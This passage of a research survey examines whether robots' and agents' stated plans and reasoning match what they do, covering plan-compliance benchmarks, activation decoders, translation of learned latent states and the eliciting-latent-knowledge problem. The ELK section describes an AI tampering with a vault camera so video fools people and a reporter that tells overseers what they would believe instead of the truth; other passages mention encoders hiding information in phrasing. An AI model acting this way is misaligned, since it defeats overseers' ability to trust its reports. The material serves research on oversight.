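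They chose these tasks because all ten take place in the same scene, so the camera image cannot show which one the robot should do. Wrong reasoning did less harm in other sets of tasks, where the image gives more information about what to do. A robot's text is probably a weaker guide to its behaviour when the robot could have acted on the image alone. Models also differ in how closely they follow the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which GraspVLA received reasoning that contradicted its instruction. It did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the task in the instruction.

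*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the same dependence by making a robot model act after only part of its reasoning. The further this early action is from the one it takes after the full reasoning, the more the remaining text must have affected the action. The distance was notably small when the model had written no reasoning, probably because it had originally learned to act without any. A small distance is hard to interpret, though, since good reasoning may confirm an obvious action.

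A robot that uses its written plan to guide its movements may still fail to carry the plan out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot model to write a list of steps, note which are done and state the next one before moving. On familiar tasks, its written plans were correct 100% of the time in one test, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might write that it will pick up the soup but pick up the cream cheese instead. In such cases, the correct plan is a poor predictor of what the robot does.

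Their remedy, called SEAL, checks the movements before the robot makes them:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It proposes ten different sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. GPT-4o compares the first image of the task and the predicted last image with the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

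SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks, an improvement of about 8%. When the background and camera angle changed, its success rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. The check cannot help if none of the ten proposals matches the text.

These results are probably better than a robot would achieve in a real kitchen, because the robot acted in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes. A real robot would need a learned world model, and any mistake in that model's predictions could lead the robot to accept a bad sequence of actions. Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object.

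Training may improve a model's actions without improving the text it writes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes reasoning before it plans a path. One version was trained only to imitate examples, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged 200 pairs of texts against the camera images. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to an expert's even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse.

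They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the image, the reason fits the description, the decision fits the reason, and the path fits both the reason and the decision. Rewarding the driving model for this consistency gave it a faithfulness score 4% higher than an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and 18% higher than training on path error alone.

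Consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a network could choose its path in some other way and still write text that fits it. A better test is to change what the text gives as the reason. If the car is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, it should drive straight once someone edits the tree out of the image. On a set of edited images of rare situations like this, the newly trained model responded to the changes 1.6 times as much as a leading model did.

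### Agents that write a plan and then carry it out

An agent that writes a plan for a whole task has to keep to it while new observations arrive, whereas an agent that reasons about its next movement only has to follow that reasoning for a moment. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three language models tasks from four benchmarks. Each model first wrote a plan. The plan then went into the prompt of an ordinary agent that used the same model and reasoned and acted one step at a time.

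A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the range over the three models:

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
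| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The WebArena row is the least certain, because the paper's text gives 66% to 69% for all plans.

Longer plans do worse on this strict measure partly because one missing step is enough to fail. In ALFWorld, the three models followed about 41% of plans with four or five steps. If they had carried out each step independently and with the same reliability, they would have followed about 28% of plans with six or seven steps, but the actual average was 12%. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, or the agents may drift away from a plan as their record of observations grows.

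The percentages are also rough. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement had a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the program and the two people was about the same. It is often unclear whether an action counts as a certain step, particularly if the plan is vague.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that run the plan themselves and call the language model for one step at a time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate in ALFWorld rose from 48% to 56% with a fixed plan and to 63% with a plan the model could revise after each step. It reached 92% when the agent tried several plans and kept the best attempt. An owner could not use that last method in a kitchen, because the first attempt may already have broken the glass. With a revisable plan, the agent may keep to its latest plan and still depart from the one the owner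 heard.

An agent made to follow its steps in order may still not finish them. With the fixed plan, the same model completed every step in only 59% of tasks before it ran out of allowed actions.

An agent's behaviour can also match a plan by coincidence. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs. Here the plan came from the prompt, and it had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write the fix and validate it. The researchers combined three scores into one measure of compliance:

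$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

PPC is the share of the planned phases that appear, and POC is the share that appear in the right order. PPF falls if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, writes a fix and stops has a PPC and a POC of 0.5 and a PPF of 1, so its compliance is 0.63.

When the researchers removed the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small still mostly worked through the same four phases. When they told it to write the fix before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first. Much of its high compliance with the standard plan must therefore come from habits learned in training. Testing whether a plan guides an agent requires changing the plan and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it, much as Trinh and colleagues changed the robot's text.

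Repeating the plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and generally raised the models' success rates, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as other text accumulates. On a harder set of bugs, average compliance fell by 13%.

Liu and colleagues scored their runs far more easily than Oota and colleagues did. Two people and a program sorted actions into the four phases with almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.99). An owner could notice a departure much more easily if a robot stated its plan in a few clearly defined steps, though the statement would contain less detail. Neither team tested the strongest current models, which may well keep to their plans better.

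### Plans that a language model does not write down

Language models also plan without writing the plan down. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that by the end of this line, the model's activations already represented words that could end the next one, such as "rabbit". Activations are the vectors that a network computes as it processes text, and they are as unreadable as Dreamer's latent states.

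Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a decoder that turns activations into text. The decoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it.
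2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training improves both parts by reducing the distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the description and *AR* is the reconstructor. If the description leaves out something that affects the activation, the reconstruction gets worse. Nobody has to supply a correct description, so this method needs no narrator during the main training. Earlier decoders learned to answer questions whose answers researchers already knew from the text the model had processed. Like Somniloquy's translator, they depended on somebody choosing what to ask or describe.

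The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But a good reconstruction does not require a true or even readable description, because the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this risk by first training both parts on ordinary summaries of text and by penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

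The descriptions still contain false details. If a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes instead of trusting single statements. The owner of a household robot could not rely on themes, because they need to know whether the glass will end up on the shelf or on the floor.

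### Changing the rhyme

At the line break after "grab it", the decoder's description of Opus 4.6's activation contained repeated references to a rabbit. This could have been a plan for the next line or just an association with carrots. To find out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave the direction of the change. The researchers added it to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

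$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Without the change, the second line ended in "a starving rabbit". With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, for example "a ferocious mouse". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the change broke the poem's rhyme as well as replacing the model's choice of word. An activation at the line break therefore influenced a word that the model wrote several words later.

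The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer of the network, that it may be spread over several words, or that the reconstructor may have captured it imperfectly.

### Locating a plan before translating it

Dreamer's rollout is a series of imagined states generated in order, one for each future step, so it is clear from the start which vectors make up the plan and which moment each one represents. A language model's activations have no such labels, so a researcher has to find the word and layer where a plan is represented, and then show that the decoder is describing a plan for later text and not a passing association. The rhyme was an easy case because a couplet's form shows where a plan would be useful and when it should take effect. A plan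 for vacuuming a table might be spread over hundreds of words and might not exist as a complete sequence at any one point.

One advantage of a plan in the activations is that the model uses those activations when it writes, so changing them can change what it does. By contrast, editing the imagined states in a Dreamer rollout after the agent had started to act would not change its behaviour.

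## Testing whether the words match the plan and the outcome

Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their evaluation cannot show whether a mismatch between text and outcome comes from the world model or the translator. The problem remains even if the simulator replays the planned actions exactly, so that the agent cannot depart from its plan.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

Suppose a robot wipes a table and the table ends up dry. There are four ways to get there:

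| World model predicts | Translator writes | Does the text match the outcome? | Does the text match the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | "dry" | Yes | Yes |
| Dry | "wet" | No | No |
| Wet | "wet" | No | Yes |
| Wet | "dry" | Yes | No |

Somniloquy's evaluation compares the text only with the outcome. It therefore counts a text as a success if it misreports a wrong prediction but happens to match the outcome, and as a failure if it faithfully reports a wrong prediction.

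Let *w* be the share of cases in which the world model is wrong and *t* the share in which the translator is wrong. If the errors are independent and there are only two possible outcomes, the text matches the outcome with probability

$$(1-w)(1-t) + wt$$

The match rate alone is not enough to determine the share of faithful translations. If the match rate is 82%, the translator and the world model could each be wrong 10% of the time, in which case 90% of translations are faithful. The translator could also be perfect and the world model wrong 18% of the time, in which case all translations are faithful. If instead the world model is perfect and the translator is wrong 18% of the time, 82% are faithful.

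If both components are wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the errors cancel in only 1% of cases. They cancel far more often if the translator has learned to depart from the plan specifically when the plan is wrong about the world, which some training methods encourage.

### Tests that separate the errors

One test bypasses the world model's prediction. The robot carries out the plan, the encoder turns the recorded images into latent states, and the translator describes those states instead of the predicted ones. Any remaining errors come from the translator or from details the encoder lost. When Wu and colleagues ran this test on FOREWARN, its accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

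The interpretation of such a result depends on how the translator was trained. FOREWARN's language model was trained on imagined states, so states encoded from real images differ slightly from its training data. This may hide part of the benefit of using the real future, in which case the world model's mistakes do more harm than the three points suggest. Somniloquy's translator was instead trained on states based on observations, so it should perform best in this test. If it did much worse on imagined states, the predictions might be wrong, or the translator might just be bad at translating vectors of that kind.

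Another test decodes the imagined states into images. A person can then compare the text with the decoded images to judge the translation, and compare the decoded images with the recorded ones to judge the prediction. Wu and colleagues published only separate totals for FOREWARN's world model and its narrations. If both totals refer to what really happened, the two could have agreed in anywhere from 14 to 18 of the 20 cup trials. A count of trials for each combination of right or wrong prediction and right or wrong narration would have given the exact number.

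The decoder also learned to turn latent states into pixels, so its images can be wrong or incomplete. It can blur a small object, and it can't show whether an opaque cup is full even if the latent state represents this. If the text and image disagree, either could be wrong, but agreement is fairly good evidence that both match the latent state, because the two components learned from different targets.

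A researcher can also alter a latent state and see whether the text changes. For example, they could encode two photographs of the same table, one with a glass and one without, and swap the resulting states. The word "glass" should appear in only one of the two descriptions. A cruder test gives the translator states from a different plan. Any score the translator still gets must come from stock phrases rather than from the plan.

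If the text doesn't change, the translator may be ignoring the glass, or the glass may never have been in the latent state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, and found that they also worked in settings unlike those they were trained on. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept the oracle fails to put into words. Checking whether the latent state contains the glass therefore requires a separate classifier, like the one Kwon and colleagues trained to detect obstacles.

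A translator built on a pretrained language model can also get the right answer by guessing. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods in which one language model describes another's activations, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3, the best method was right 64% of the time, but an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that received the original text and no activations did equally well. With Ministral, the copy without activations did better, by 68% to 61%.

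In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the describing model knowledge that the model under study lacked. The describing model often answered from its own knowledge, so its description of the other model was wrong. Similarly, a language model describing a robot's plan could use what it knows about glasses near elbows to write a sensible sentence without reading the plan.

The control for this is to withhold the imagined states and provide only the first image and the actions. FOREWARN's version without a world model is close to this, and it did far worse.

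### Training sentences that correct the plan

Somniloquy's and FOREWARN's translators are both trained to reproduce a narrator's description of what happened in a recording, whatever the latent state represents. Strictly speaking, then, neither translator learned to describe latent states, although all of these tests assume that it did.

FOREWARN trains its language model on imagined states paired with narrations of real outcomes. Suppose that whenever the arm reaches across the table, the world model imagines that a glass stays upright, but in 70 of 100 such recordings the glass falls. The translation loss is lowest if the language model gives "falls" a probability of 0.7 in these cases. If it then always writes the more probable word, its sentences match the outcome in 70 cases but match the plan in none. A faithful translator would always write that the glass stays upright, which matches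 the outcome in only 30 cases.

This only works if the world model makes regular errors that the language model can detect from the latent states, such as errors in predicting a reach across the table. Random errors have no pattern for the language model to learn.

Somniloquy pairs its descriptions with states based on observations, which contain much less error to correct. Its narrator works from the simulator's complete record, so it can still add things that the latent state lacks. Suppose a cup behind the toaster, which the camera never shows, falls over whenever the robot slams a drawer, and the narrator mentions it every time. The translator may then learn to write about a falling cup whenever the latent states represent a slammed drawer.

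Neither system pairs an imagined state with a description of what the model imagined. A narrator could provide one by describing the decoded images, much as Gemini does in Yuan and colleagues' system. The narrator's descriptions would reflect the plan's mistakes and any the decoder adds.

The corrected sentence is more useful to the owner of the glass. But the correction comes from old recordings and may not hold in a different kitchen, where the sentence could be wrong about both the plan and the outcome. An engineer who read that the glass will fall would also wrongly conclude that the world model had predicted it, and so would miss the fault.

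A translator that describes the imagined future and one that describes the real future write the same sentence when the two futures match, so telling the translators apart requires cases where the futures differ. A researcher could create such cases in the teleporter environment by freezing the world model, moving the teleporters' destinations, and training a translator on new recordings. In the imagined future, the agent would still arrive at the old destinations. A faithful translator would name those, while one trained the way FOREWARN's was would probably learn to name the new ones.

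### Translating messages between agents

Earlier researchers had to translate vectors without matching sentences. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. Training produces a code, called neuralese, that nobody designed. People can play the same game and send each other messages in English, but they may use a different strategy, so a person's message may not mean the same thing as the vector an agent sends in the same situation.

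Andreas and colleagues therefore define a translation by its effect on a listener. A vector and an English phrase mean the same if they lead the listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. If the speaker observes $x_a$ and the listener observes $x_b$, the listener's belief after a message *z* is

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

The best translation of *z* is the phrase *z′* with the smallest average difference in belief:

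$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. To learn how people use the phrases, the researchers recorded nearly 400 driving games between pairs of people.

They compared this with direct translation, which picks the phrase that people most often use in the situations where agents send the vector. Somniloquy's translation loss similarly rewards the most probable sentence. But a common phrase may fit so many situations that the listener learns very little from it.

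In one test, a simulated human listener read a translated message from a car and had to decide which of two situations the car had been in. With belief matching, the listener was right 57% of the time, not much better than the 50% it got with random phrases. It was right 45% of the time with direct translation and 77% with messages from people.

The paper also shows how a useful translation can be untrue. In a simple game, a speaker knows which of three shapes is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever for "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a word for hexagon, but the listener's can only distinguish shapes with few sides from shapes with many. The target is a large hexagon. "Many" is the more accurate translation, but only "few" makes sure the listener pulls the right lever. Andreas and colleagues favoured accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the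 agents as well as work with them.

Andreas and colleagues prove that accurate translations cannot lead to much worse decisions in a simplified game with a single message and rewards between 0 and 1. If the average difference in belief is at most *D*, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. This limit is 0.1 when *D* = 0.005, but it rises to 1, the whole range of possible rewards, when *D* = 0.5, so the proof guarantees nothing for poor translations.

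Unlike the word "few", FOREWARN's corrected sentences are true of the world and false only of the plan. Belief matching would not rule them out, because the beliefs it matches are about what the speaker observed, not about how its network interpreted it. If a car's network treats lamp posts as other cars and sends the same vector for both, belief matching translates the vector as something like "a car or a lamp post". That translation doesn't show that the network mistakes lamp posts for cars, which an engineer would want to know.

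One could test a translation of an imagined future by comparing its reader's beliefs with the world model's distribution over futures, since there is no observation to match. The translation would be faithful if its reader expected what the world model predicts, with the same confidence. In the teleporter environment, a sentence based on one rollout would usually fail this test, because it would leave the reader certain of a single destination.

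### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem with the same structure but a more capable model. In its main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. To forecast such a video, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

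A second component, the reporter, reads this internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People supply correct answers for simple cases, hoping the reporter will also answer honestly in cases they cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would fit the training answers equally well: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces those mistakes.

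In plan verbalisation, the world model is the predictor, the translator is the reporter, and the narrator supplies the training answers. People wrote FOREWARN's narrations from camera images. If the robot cracks a cup on the side facing away from the cameras, they describe a successful grasp. A translator trained on enough such examples would leave out the crack even if the latent states represented it.

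The vault's predictor represents facts that people can't see, so a bad reporter leaves things out. But a bad translator for today's robot world models adds things, because those models usually represent less than the narrator can observe. In both cases, training rewards agreement with somebody's description, which does not come from the latent state.

Early the following year, the center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main type of proposal. Several proposals resemble ways of testing or training a plan translator.

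Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, since a human simulator gives the same answer for any two situations that look alike on camera. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to generate any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary without being true. For the same reason, the swapped-glass test has to check that the right word appears or disappears, not just that the text changes.

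Another proposal was to edit the predictor's state until the reporter's answer to one question changes, rerun the rest of the prediction, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. This test fails if the reporter detects the edit and makes up a consistent story about it. That is less of a worry for a translator that never encountered edited states in training, because training gave it no incentive to learn to do this.

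A third group would reward answers from which another model could work out the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing, letting the other model succeed while a human reader learns nothing true. Still, this kind of training does not require anyone to describe outcomes, so it would not teach a translator to correct the world model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained their decoder for language models in a similar way. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly reward the recovery of single activations. A plan translator would also have to capture what changes from one state to the next.

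Researchers can also train the reporter in a simulation where the true answers are known, as in Somniloquy. Camera tricks can't fool a narrator that works from the simulator's own record. The center objects that simulations are rarely realistic enough, and that a reporter that translates honestly in a simulation may not do so in the real world.

These counterexamples may be unlikely, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any consistent scenario in which it fails. They say it is not obvious which kind of reporter would result from training. Somniloquy's small translator, which learns all its English from a narrator's rules, seems unlikely to develop a model of human judgement. Llama is more likely to, because it has already learned from a great deal of text how people describe what they see. A translator can learn to correct a world model's error without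 modelling human judgement, if the error occurs often enough.

### What the scores miss

Even with a reliable reference text, a score may not reflect the errors that matter to an owner. Suppose the correct description of a plan is "I will clear the table, throw away your letters and wash plates". It has twelve words, none of them repeated. The table compares BLEU-4, which counts shared word sequences, with the share of the three announced events that the text gets right:

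| Text | BLEU-4 | Events right |
|---|---|---|
| "pans" instead of "plates" at the end | 0.90 | 2 of 3 |
| "leaflets" instead of "letters" in the middle | 0.73 | 2 of 3 |
| "I will clear the table and wash plates" | 0.42 | 2 of 3 |
| "Your letters go in the bin after I clear the table; the plates get washed" | 0 | 3 of 3 |

BLEU-4 gives the only correct text the lowest score. The text with "leaflets" gets 0.73, although an owner who read it would let the robot go ahead and lose the letters. Counting events scores the paraphrase more fairly, but it gives the letters and the plates equal weight.

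Wu and colleagues tested how well several scores distinguished narrations of different grasp outcomes. They took 16 narrations each of the robot grasping a cup by the handle, grasping it by the rim, and failing to grasp it, and compared them in pairs. ROUGE-L, which like BLEU measures shared wording, often gave pairs with different outcomes the same score as pairs with the same outcome. So did a measure of the similarity between sentence vectors. The narrations differed mainly in the few words that described the outcome. When GPT-4o scored the same pairs, a threshold of about 0.7 separated most pairs with the same outcome from those with different outcomes.

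Pappa and colleagues check the directions in DILLO's text against the simulator, so their movement score needs no reference text. But the scoring program leaves out any movement the text does not mention. If the gripper moves left and knocks the object to the floor, "the gripper moves left" still gets a full score.

The matching rules can also mark a correct sentence as wrong. If a word like "motionless" appears anywhere in the text, the program records that the object did not move. "The arm stays motionless while the ball rolls left" would count as a wrong description of the ball.

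A language model used as a judge can handle paraphrases and unusual word order. The judge behind DILLO's fact score gives each fact in the reference description a mark $m_i$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is the average over all the facts *F*:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i=1}^{|F|} m_i$$

The formula measures how much of the reference the text covers. It doesn't penalize invented facts, so a text that falsely adds that the glass is safe loses no points unless the reference mentions the glass. If the glass is one of ten facts in the reference and the text gets only that one wrong, it scores 0.9.

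Judges may also score certain styles higher. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4o scored narrations it had written from decoded images and narrations from the Llama model that had no world model. Its own averaged 0.58 and Llama's 0.51, although the researchers found the two about equally accurate. This may be because GPT-4o awards partial credit or favours its own way of writing.

Human raters can notice a broken glass that no program was written to detect, but they can judge only what they are shown. DILLO's raters saw one image from before the action chunk and one from after it, so they could not see anything that happened in between, such as a collision that left no trace. They also compared the text with the outcome, so their ratings measure prediction and translation together. To rate faithfulness, they would have needed decoded images of a plan, and DILLO has no imagined states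 to decode.

Vague sentences are a problem for all these methods. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test of activation oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A sentence such as "The robot continues with its task" is almost never false, so a rater asked only about accuracy may give it a high mark.

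A better score for plan translation would start from a list of facts that the owner cares about, such as which objects will move, where they will end up and whether anything will break. For each fact, a researcher would record its value in the text, in the decoded rollout and in the recording of what happened. Counting the combinations would give separate error rates for the translator and the world model, and would show how often their errors cancel. The researcher would count facts missing from the text separately, so a translator could not improve its score by omitting them.

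## Using a stated plan to choose, refuse or set behaviour

If an agent states its plan before acting, the agent or its owner can still change the plan. A robot can describe several plans and carry out the best one, reject a plan whose description predicts failure, or ask its owner which outcome they want. The owner can also write the description first, and the robot can learn to make it true. The more an agent's behaviour depends on these descriptions, the more harm a wrong one does.

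### Choosing among narrated plans

FOREWARN, the robot-arm system that narrates imagined states, uses its narrations to pick a plan:

1. The policy proposes 100 plans from the same starting point.
2. A program merges similar ones until six distinct plans remain.
3. The world model imagines the result of each plan, and the language model writes a sentence about it.
4. The same language model receives the instruction and all six sentences, and answers a multiple-choice question about which plan fits best.
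5. The robot carries out that plan.

Wu and colleagues tested this on three tasks: picking up a cup, picking up a bag of crisps, and moving a fork into a bowl. A trial counted as a success only if the robot did the task the way the user wanted. They then changed the instructions so that a different plan became the right one. For example, the robot first had to serve a cup of water to a guest, so it should hold the handle. In the changed version, the handle had oil on it, so the robot should hold the rim.

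| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, changed | Bag, changed | Fork, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Classifier on the imagined latent states | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Language model that picks without narrating | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Narrations without a world model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

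The classifier did as well as FOREWARN with the original instructions, so putting the outcomes into words brought no advantage there. When the instructions changed, it did worse than the policy alone. It had learned which latent states counted as success under the original instructions and did not receive the new ones, so it presumably kept choosing the handle.

The language model that picked a plan directly from the latent states is a fairer comparison, because it can take in a new instruction. It also did much worse than FOREWARN after the change. Writing each outcome down first seems to let the model apply general knowledge, such as that an oily handle is slippery. In the last row, inaccurate narrations were hardly better than none, so the narrations also have to be accurate.

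Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each method, but each success rate probably comes from 10, because all thirty rates are multiples of 0.1 and the published error margins match 10 trials. Ten trials are still enough to show that the classifier failed on the changed cup task.

The changed instructions all depended on details that the training narrations covered, such as where the gripper holds the object. Six sentences about handles and rims would have been little help if the user had asked the robot not to spill any water.

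### Choosing actions by the answers they lead to

A Semantic World Model chooses actions without describing any plan. Berg and colleagues define a task as a list of questions about the future, each with a desired answer $A^*_i$ and a weight $W_i$. The value of an action sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the model gives to these answers:

$$V(S, a_{1:n}) = \sum_i W_i \; p(A^*_i \mid S,\, a_{1:n},\, Q_i)$$

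The simplest planner tries many random action sequences, shifts its next guesses towards the highest-value ones, and repeats. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts at reaching an object or separating blocks. On harder tasks, this search would need too many runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, so an ordinary policy proposes a sequence and the planner adjusts the actions step by step in the direction that raises the value.

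This raised the average success rate from 14.4% to 81.6% on LangTable's block tasks and from 45.3% to 76.0% on OGBench's cube tasks. On four tasks that each involved moving two blocks in turn, the average rose from 4% to 56%. The method also helped in unfamiliar scenes, by 28 points with new blocks and 15 points with a new background.

Berg and colleagues wrote the questions and weights for these tests by hand, and anything the questions leave out has no effect on the choice. An owner worried about a glass could add "Is the glass still upright?" with the desired answer "yes" and a large weight. The planner would then look for actions that keep the glass upright, if the model had learned to answer questions of that type.

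### Rejecting actions before they fail

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if all are bad. DILLO, which predicts outcomes from a policy's latent state, labels each action chunk Positive or Negative. The policy proposes five chunks, and the robot carries out one labelled Positive. If all five are Negative, it carries out one anyway so that it never has to stop. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot about to knock over a glass should stop and wait.

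Pappa and colleagues compared success rates with and without DILLO:

| Tasks | Policy alone | DILLO, 1 billion parameters | DILLO, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 65.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Sweep-Into | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Drawer-Open | 75.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 82.0% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.0% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
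| LIBERO-10 | 64.0% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| LIBERO-90 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 70.5% |

The first three rows are single tasks with 20 episodes each, so the improvement on Soccer from 65% to 80% is three more successes. Pappa and colleagues report an average gain of 9.3 points. Taking the better of the two models in each row and leaving out LIBERO-90 gives this number. The larger model's average gain over all eight rows is 7.0 points.

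On LIBERO-90, which has 90 tasks, both models made the policy slightly worse. To investigate, Pappa and colleagues ran 900 episodes, varying how readily DILLO rejected chunks. Moderate rejection raised success by 1.7% overall, and by 17.5% on tasks where the policy alone succeeded less than 70% of the time. Stricter rejection lowered success by 4.4%. They conclude that the threshold should depend on the task.

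The accuracy of the verdicts, which averaged 91.4% on MetaWorld, poorly predicts how much they help. With the larger model, success rose by six points on LIBERO-Object, where the verdicts were 81.2% accurate, but fell on LIBERO-90, where they were 85.7% accurate. A filter helps if good chunks pass more often than bad ones in the current situation. If DILLO rejects every correct way of opening a particular drawer, only wrong chunks pass, however accurate it is elsewhere.

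DILLO's main advantage is speed, at 0.26 to 0.38 seconds per decision. FOREWARN's robot would stand still for 3.7 seconds before every 4.3 seconds of movement (64 actions at 15 per second). On LIBERO-10, the smaller DILLO model added only about three seconds per episode, partly because episodes became 36% shorter.

DILLO, the faster system, is probably less flexible. Its verdicts reflect what counted as progress during training, so they could be wrong when the instruction changes, as those of FOREWARN's classifier were. Another language model could compare DILLO's descriptions with the new instruction, but that would use up some of the time saved.

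### Deciding when to ask

Sometimes the descriptions are clear but the instruction is not. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan and colleagues present Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which adds the option "none of the above" to the list of narrated plans. A language model gives each option a probability, and UPS keeps every option *y* whose probability reaches a threshold τ:

$$C = \{\, y : P(y) \ge \tau \,\}$$

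What the robot does next depends on which options remain:

- **One plan.** The robot carries it out.
- **Several options.** The robot asks the user which one they meant, and updates the instruction with the answer.
- **Only "none of the above".** The robot asks a person to take over the controls. A small network later learns from these corrections how to adjust the policy's actions.

The threshold, τ, comes from conformal prediction. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 starting situations with instructions, half of them ambiguous, and marked every correct option at each stage of the task. For each situation, they noted the lowest probability that the language model gave to any correct option. They set τ so that 69 of these 80 values were at or above it. For new situations of the same kind, this guarantees that the remaining options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time.

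A robot could meet this guarantee by keeping every option and always asking, so the probabilities also have to be informative. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten sampled plans put it in the right-hand hole. A language model tends to choose that hole confidently, since every plan on offer ends there. UPS first has the model list what the user might mean, and then judge the options for each possible meaning θ of the instruction $\mathcal{L}$, given the narrations $\ell_{1:K}$:

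$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \ell_{1:K}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

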